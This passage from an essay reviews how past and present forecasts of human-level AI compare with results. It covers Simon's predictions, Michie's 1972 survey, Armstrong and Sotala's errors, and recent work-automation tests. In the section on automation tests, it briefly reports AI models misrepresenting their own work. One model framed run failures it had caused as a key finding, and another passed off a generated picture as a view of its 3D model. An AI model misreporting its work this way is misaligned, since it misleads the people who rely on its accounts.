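Simon's forecast for 1980 covered any human work, and Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass people at every intellectual activity. One ordinary job that machines cannot do is enough to show that neither has come true. Minsky's forecast is harder to judge, because he allowed "few compartments of intellect" to remain beyond the reach of machines.

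Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do its employees' jobs. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an October test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models each met 65 percent of the requirements for a human employee. An employee who handed in such work would have to redo it, so this result does not mean the models did 65 percent of the job. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

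In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The result slightly understates AI's usefulness because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that AI could usually do on the first attempt. The exercise also covers the work of one small research group.

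The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, had similar results. It consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each AI system's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best system at the index's launch. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates that rise from October 2025 to July 2026 and gives the later figure as 16.1 percent. Companies have released stronger models since July, so the rate may well be higher now.

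Models finish some digital art and programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still struggle to transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, so the length of a job alone does not explain their failures. They can also misrepresent what they have done. When GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom, it made a poor 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of that 3D model. An automated judge missed many such faults and passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent.

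AI does best in software and parts of research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, under human supervision. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Hard tests soon become too easy, and people have to grade realistic ones, such as Epoch's.

Automation of physical work is further behind. By 2025, driverless taxis were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in the United States. This would have surprised Simon, who thought people would keep an advantage at driving earth-moving equipment. Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot the same year but still employed more than a million people. No robot can do the whole job of a plumber, who works in a different building every day, or a nurse, who works with different patients.

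Simon's and Good's forecasts have therefore clearly not come true. Minsky's has come much closer. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, write software and hold a conversation covers most of the compartments of intellect he might have listed in 1967. But in many of them it is not yet reliable enough to replace an ordinary employee, so calling the problem "substantially solved" would be premature. Today's language models arguably meet Good's easier standard of a "really useful artificial brain".

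### Was Simon's futurology successful?

Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in a short email exchange with William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo (Rapaport and Simon 1998). Rapaport had only asked where Simon had published the chess prediction. Simon said that he would make the predictions again, then added "Some people never seem to learn" in parentheses.

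The timing helps to explain his confidence. EQP had found the Robbins proof in October 1996, and Deep Blue and Cope's program had both succeeded in 1997. Almost four decades after the four predictions were made, three had arguably come true within about a year of each other.

Simon was right about the direction of progress but wrong about the dates of all four predictions. Critics had called the predictions irresponsible, and Dreyfus had expected computers to have only limited success at chess and difficult proofs. But Simon had predicted success within ten years, not just eventually, which could never be proved wrong. The dates mattered because his audience in 1957 advised organizations on their plans. Anyone who planned around his date for chess would have been 30 years too early, since Deep Blue didn't win until 1997.

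His reasons were only partly right. He had expected programs to succeed by using rules of thumb much as people do. Deep Blue instead relied mainly on speed, while Claude and GPT-4.5 learned from enormous amounts of text. EQP came closest to what he had in mind, since it found its proof by searching through symbols, guided by a few simple preferences. But it had to generate tens of thousands of equations, which no human mathematician would have tried.

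## Has human-level AI always been predicted about twenty years away?

The common joke that human-level AI is twenty years away and always will be fits people who publish forecasts much better than it fits AI researchers as a whole. Simon's 1960 forecast was exactly twenty years, and several other pioneers gave similar figures. But from about 1973 to the early 1990s few AI researchers forecast human-level machines at all, and in the one early survey of the field most of them expected to wait longer than twenty years. If researchers had kept predicting twenty years throughout, people would have little reason to take that forecast seriously now.

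### From high hopes to the first AI winter

During the first wave of optimism, from 1956 to about 1973, some researchers promised human-level machines, but others were more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later ran the Pentagon office that funded much early AI research, cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider wanted people and computers to work as partners in the meantime. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", in a passage Muehlhauser quotes.

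Funding fell in stages. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and none would soon, and the US government canceled its translation projects. The Pentagon's research agency reduced its AI spending in about 1973, and Britain cut most of its support after Lighthill's report. Historians disagree about how severe this first AI winter was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

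Expectations fell more clearly than funding did. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memo on government support for the field, McCarthy still thought that machines would eventually perform any intellectual task. But he wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a program with a good chance of producing it by a specific time, even though a promise might have helped secure funding. He compared the difficulty to designing an artificial animal from DNA. Four years later, he gave his range of five to 500 years.

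### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The second wave began around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists in a narrow subject. A rule for repairing cars might be "if the engine won't turn over and the headlights are dim, suspect the battery". The program compares its rules with the facts of a case, adds any conclusions that follow, and repeats this until it reaches an answer. Expert systems were still symbolic AI, but they relied on a lot of specialized knowledge instead of a general search method.

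The first commercial success was R1, which configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical company DuPont used about 100 expert systems, which saved it about $10 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

These companies were buying useful products rather than human-level machines. INPUT's market research report *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) has a section called "AI Market Exploding". The consultants Butler Cox (1987) presented expert systems to managers as a business opportunity and recalled finding only a handful of commercial projects in ordinary businesses four years earlier.

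Japan's Fifth Generation project came closer to promising general intelligence. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. In response, American companies formed a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut. When the Japanese project ended in 1992, its engineers had built fast parallel computers for running logic programs, but not the machines its planners had described.

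Researchers who remembered the 1960s were uneasy about the boom. Minsky and Roger Schank, another senior AI researcher, argued in 1984 that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. In a panel discussion the same year, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI Winter", a term that came from inside the field near the peak of the boom.

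Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial systems. Only three of the published forecasts he examined from 1971 to 1992 gave a date for something like a human-level machine. Two were by Moravec and one was by the AI researcher David Waltz, and all three extrapolated from computing power. The collection is incomplete, since Moravec alone published more than two dates in those years, but it shows no surge in forecasts when investment surged.

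The AI winter McDermott had warned of arrived in the late 1980s. People had to write and update every rule in an expert system by hand, and a system could fail badly on a case its rules did not cover. Customers were disappointed with the expert systems they had bought, but nobody had promised them a machine that could do any human job.

### Futurists and deep learning

In the 1990s a fairly close-knit group of futurists revived the larger promise. They discussed superhuman AI on email lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, and Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the collected forecasts to them and their regular correspondents. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Many of these forecasters argued from the growth of computing power, as Moravec had, because progress in AI gave little reason for optimism at the time.

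Most AI researchers were then working on narrower problems. Müller and Bostrom wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that human-level AI was still "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most research.

The present wave began around 2012, when a neural network with many layers won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This approach, called deep learning, soon led to useful products, but the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a modern name for roughly what the pioneers had hoped to build. For the first time since the 1960s, leading laboratories were openly working toward human-level machines.

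### Armstrong and Sotala's count

The best-known test of the joke is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They had 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the middle of any range, so Good's "1994, plus or minus ten years" would become 1994.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The predictions do cluster there, since an even spread over the following 75 years would have put only about 13 percent of them in that ten-year window, instead of 36 percent. But nearly two thirds fell outside the window, so "about twenty years" was not the usual answer even among people who published dates.

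Armstrong and Sotala also tested a second popular idea, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Anyone who hoped to move into a machine, as Minsky and Moravec did, would obviously be tempted to predict this. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the idea. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

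Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their waiting times looked much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same biases. That inference is weak, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date had passed, so the failures were bound to have fairly short waiting times. A forecast made in 1970 for 2050, for example, could not be among them, however poor it was.

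### The spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging claim was that experts' predicted dates for human-level AI looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the claim came from misreading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her.

The spreadsheet had a column for how each forecaster had arrived at a date, but none for whether the forecaster was an expert. The column had eight possible entries, such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" apparently meant that the forecast relied on an expert's judgment, either the forecaster's own or somebody else's, without further reasons. This label was given to 62 predictions, the same as the number of expert predictions in the paper.

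A journalist who quoted an AI researcher could therefore count as an expert, as the *Life* reporter Darrach did, while a researcher who gave an argument could count as a non-expert, as the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did. Five people, including Good and Moravec, appeared in both groups.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by what they actually did:

| Forecasters | Expected human-level AI in 10–25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
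|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, so the percentages are rough, but researchers who had chosen to work on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. Either explanation fits the table, which also doesn't show whether experts' dates are any more accurate.

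### What researchers expected in 1972

Donald Michie of Edinburgh drew up the first known survey on when human-level AI would arrive. According to *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), Michie first gave it to a small group that met on Lake Como in June 1972 to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. He then sent it to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and published the results in 1973.

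Muehlhauser gives the answers as percentages. For a computer with adult human-level intelligence, 27 percent expected to wait 20 years or less, 32 percent 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent more than 50 years. (Rounding brings the total to 101.)

The number of respondents is less clear. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63. Müller and Bostrom list the answers as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent, but these add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. Muehlhauser's percentages would fit 16, 19 and 25 people out of 60. The differences are too small to matter, and may come from reading the numbers off Michie's graph. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said very little about his method.

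The median answer was 50 years, which meant 2022. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. Even so, most did not think human-level AI was twenty years away. The 59 percent who expected it by 2022 were wrong, but the respondents still have a considerably better record than the famous forecasters, because the 42 percent who expected a longer wait have not been wrong so far.

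Powell describes Michie's interest in numerical forecasts as typical of an AI establishment known for overoptimism. Michie's survey doesn't fit that description very well. He knew that Lighthill's report threatened his funding, yet he published figures showing that only about a quarter of his colleagues expected success within twenty years. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) was also cautious, describing machines as "still remote" from a human level of thought.

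### Why published forecasts sound more optimistic

Someone who expects human-level AI soon is more likely to write about it than someone who expects nothing for 60 years. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications give no view on how fast the field would progress, and he suspects that skeptics had less reason than optimists to put their views in writing.

Published forecasts can make researchers seem more optimistic than they are if optimists are more willing to publish. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within twenty years and the other 80 expect it to take longer. If half of the optimists publish a date but only one in 20 of the others does, readers will see ten optimistic forecasts and four cautious ones, even though most of the researchers expect a longer wait.

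Armstrong and Sotala's method made this worse by counting each survey as one prediction, using its median. The 60 or so people who answered Michie's survey would therefore carry no more weight than one quotation in *Life* that Minsky said was made up. Grace notes that the collection contained only 11 other predictions from before 1980.

The later forecasts also come from a narrow range of people. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts into four groups: five by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by the futurists of the 1990s, 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, so the 29 is probably a slip for 19. The first three groups would then make up 71 percent of the total, which matches Muehlhauser's figure of about 70 percent. With either number, most of the forecasts came from people who knew each other or answered the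 same interviewer.

### What later surveys found

In the main surveys from 2012 on, respondents estimated the year by which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing. The definition of human-level AI varied between surveys, so the dates in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Year | Who answered | What they had to date | Median answer | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | About 60 computer scientists | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | 50 years |
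| 2006 | 123 people at a Dartmouth anniversary conference | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | More than 50 years |
| 2012–13 | 170 conference participants and AI researchers | Most human professions, done as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 years |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task, done better and more cheaply than by people | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2022 | 2047 | 24 years |
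| 2026 | LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters | 90 percent of non-physical tasks, done better than top experts | 2050 | 24 years |

Only the recent surveys produced forecasts close to twenty years. In 2006, 50 years after the Dartmouth workshop, 41 percent of the audience thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent expected it to take more than 50 years.

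Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey, found no significant change overall since 2016. But researchers who had answered both times moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076, so their expected wait grew from 46 years to 57. Between 2022 and 2023, as language models improved quickly, researchers' median date moved 13 years earlier.

Answers also depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts, which ran the 2022 and 2023 surveys, asked some people when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the 2023 medians were more than 69 years apart, although the two dates should be similar because occupations consist of tasks. The 2047 date is therefore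 an imprecise measure of what researchers believe.

Readers can also misunderstand the results. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which organizes LEAP, first presented one result as a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. As a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains, the institute had asked what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. Someone could be certain that progress would be slow and still expect 23 percent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

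### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company and develops into superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measured progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the developments forecast for 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July they revised the figure to about 75 percent.

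On November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group about the pace of progress, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. A superhuman AI researcher is a narrower achievement than a human-level machine, since it covers only AI research, and the change in their forecasts depends heavily on that single uncertain estimate.

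In October, Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes an annual review of AI, made a vaguer forecast of "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) objects in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich did not define AGI, so nobody can grade the forecast fairly. The LEAP panel defined AGI and gave a median of 2050. Part of the 23-year gap may come from the panel's definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of experts at no more than five times the cost. The panel also answered in April and May, before AI's major mathematical results in the fall.

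Other experts have brought their dates forward since then. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on November 19 that some thought superintelligent AI might arrive the following year. But in a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers, cited by Voss (2026) in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

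### Have recent forecasts been too fast or too slow?

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He had forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most other forecasters.

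The largest error concerned mathematical research. In the latest large survey, conducted in December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved in 2026. Alpöge guided Claude to the proof, so a strict reader might not count it as AI's own solution, but few of the researchers surveyed can have expected even this much so soon.

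AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. By September it had graded five prominent predictions, and only one had come true, that of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

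The two results are compatible, because the site selects "the loudest public predictions" and Todd looked mainly at panels and surveys. Todd thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. One prediction that the site counts as a failure fits this pattern. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. Claude reached that level about 18 months later, though only at Anthropic.

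### What should past misses do to confidence now?

The best case for discounting present forecasts is that forecasters could be repeating the pioneers' mistake. The pioneers saw programs solve problems with clear answers and expected the same methods to work on vaguer ones. Today's most impressive results also come from fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Models do much worse at open-ended work, such as the jobs at Epoch AI.

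Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, not to enter another winter, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this will end in superintelligence, and they think that how quickly people and organizations change will determine how soon AI's effects arrive.

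Armstrong and Sotala had a more general reason for doubt, which was that experts judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback about human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", steady work whose duration people can estimate fairly well, from insight, which arrives unpredictably. If human-level AI still needs a new idea, nobody can use trends in computing power or test scores to predict when someone will have it.

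However, today's forecasters have evidence the pioneers lacked. They can predict test scores, revenue and the speed of research, and learn within months how far off they were. Participants in the 2025 exercise described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* were about right on test scores but underestimated revenue. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. Machines may also supply some of the missing insight. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem whose solution nobody could date was the Riemann hypothesis.

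This evidence is strongest for the tasks that are easiest to measure. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. Good forecasts of test scores therefore do not guarantee good forecasts of when AI will be able to do most jobs.

A short forecast deserves less weight if researchers would have made it anyway. Suppose someone puts the chance of human-level machines arriving within five years at 10 percent. If leading researchers always predict early success, another such prediction should leave that figure unchanged. If they are three times as likely to predict it when success is near as when it is not, the figure should rise to 25 percent. Researchers in the 1960s predicted early success when it was far off. But the quiet years after 1973 and the long waits forecast in the surveys show that researchers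 do not always predict early success, so their recent change of mind is some evidence that human-level AI is near.

Past errors are a better reason to widen the range of dates in a forecast than to move it later. Simon expected a computer chess champion 30 years too early, while the researchers surveyed in 2024 expected a solution to a great mathematical problem about 28 years too late. Adding a few decades to every forecast would have corrected the first error but doubled the second.
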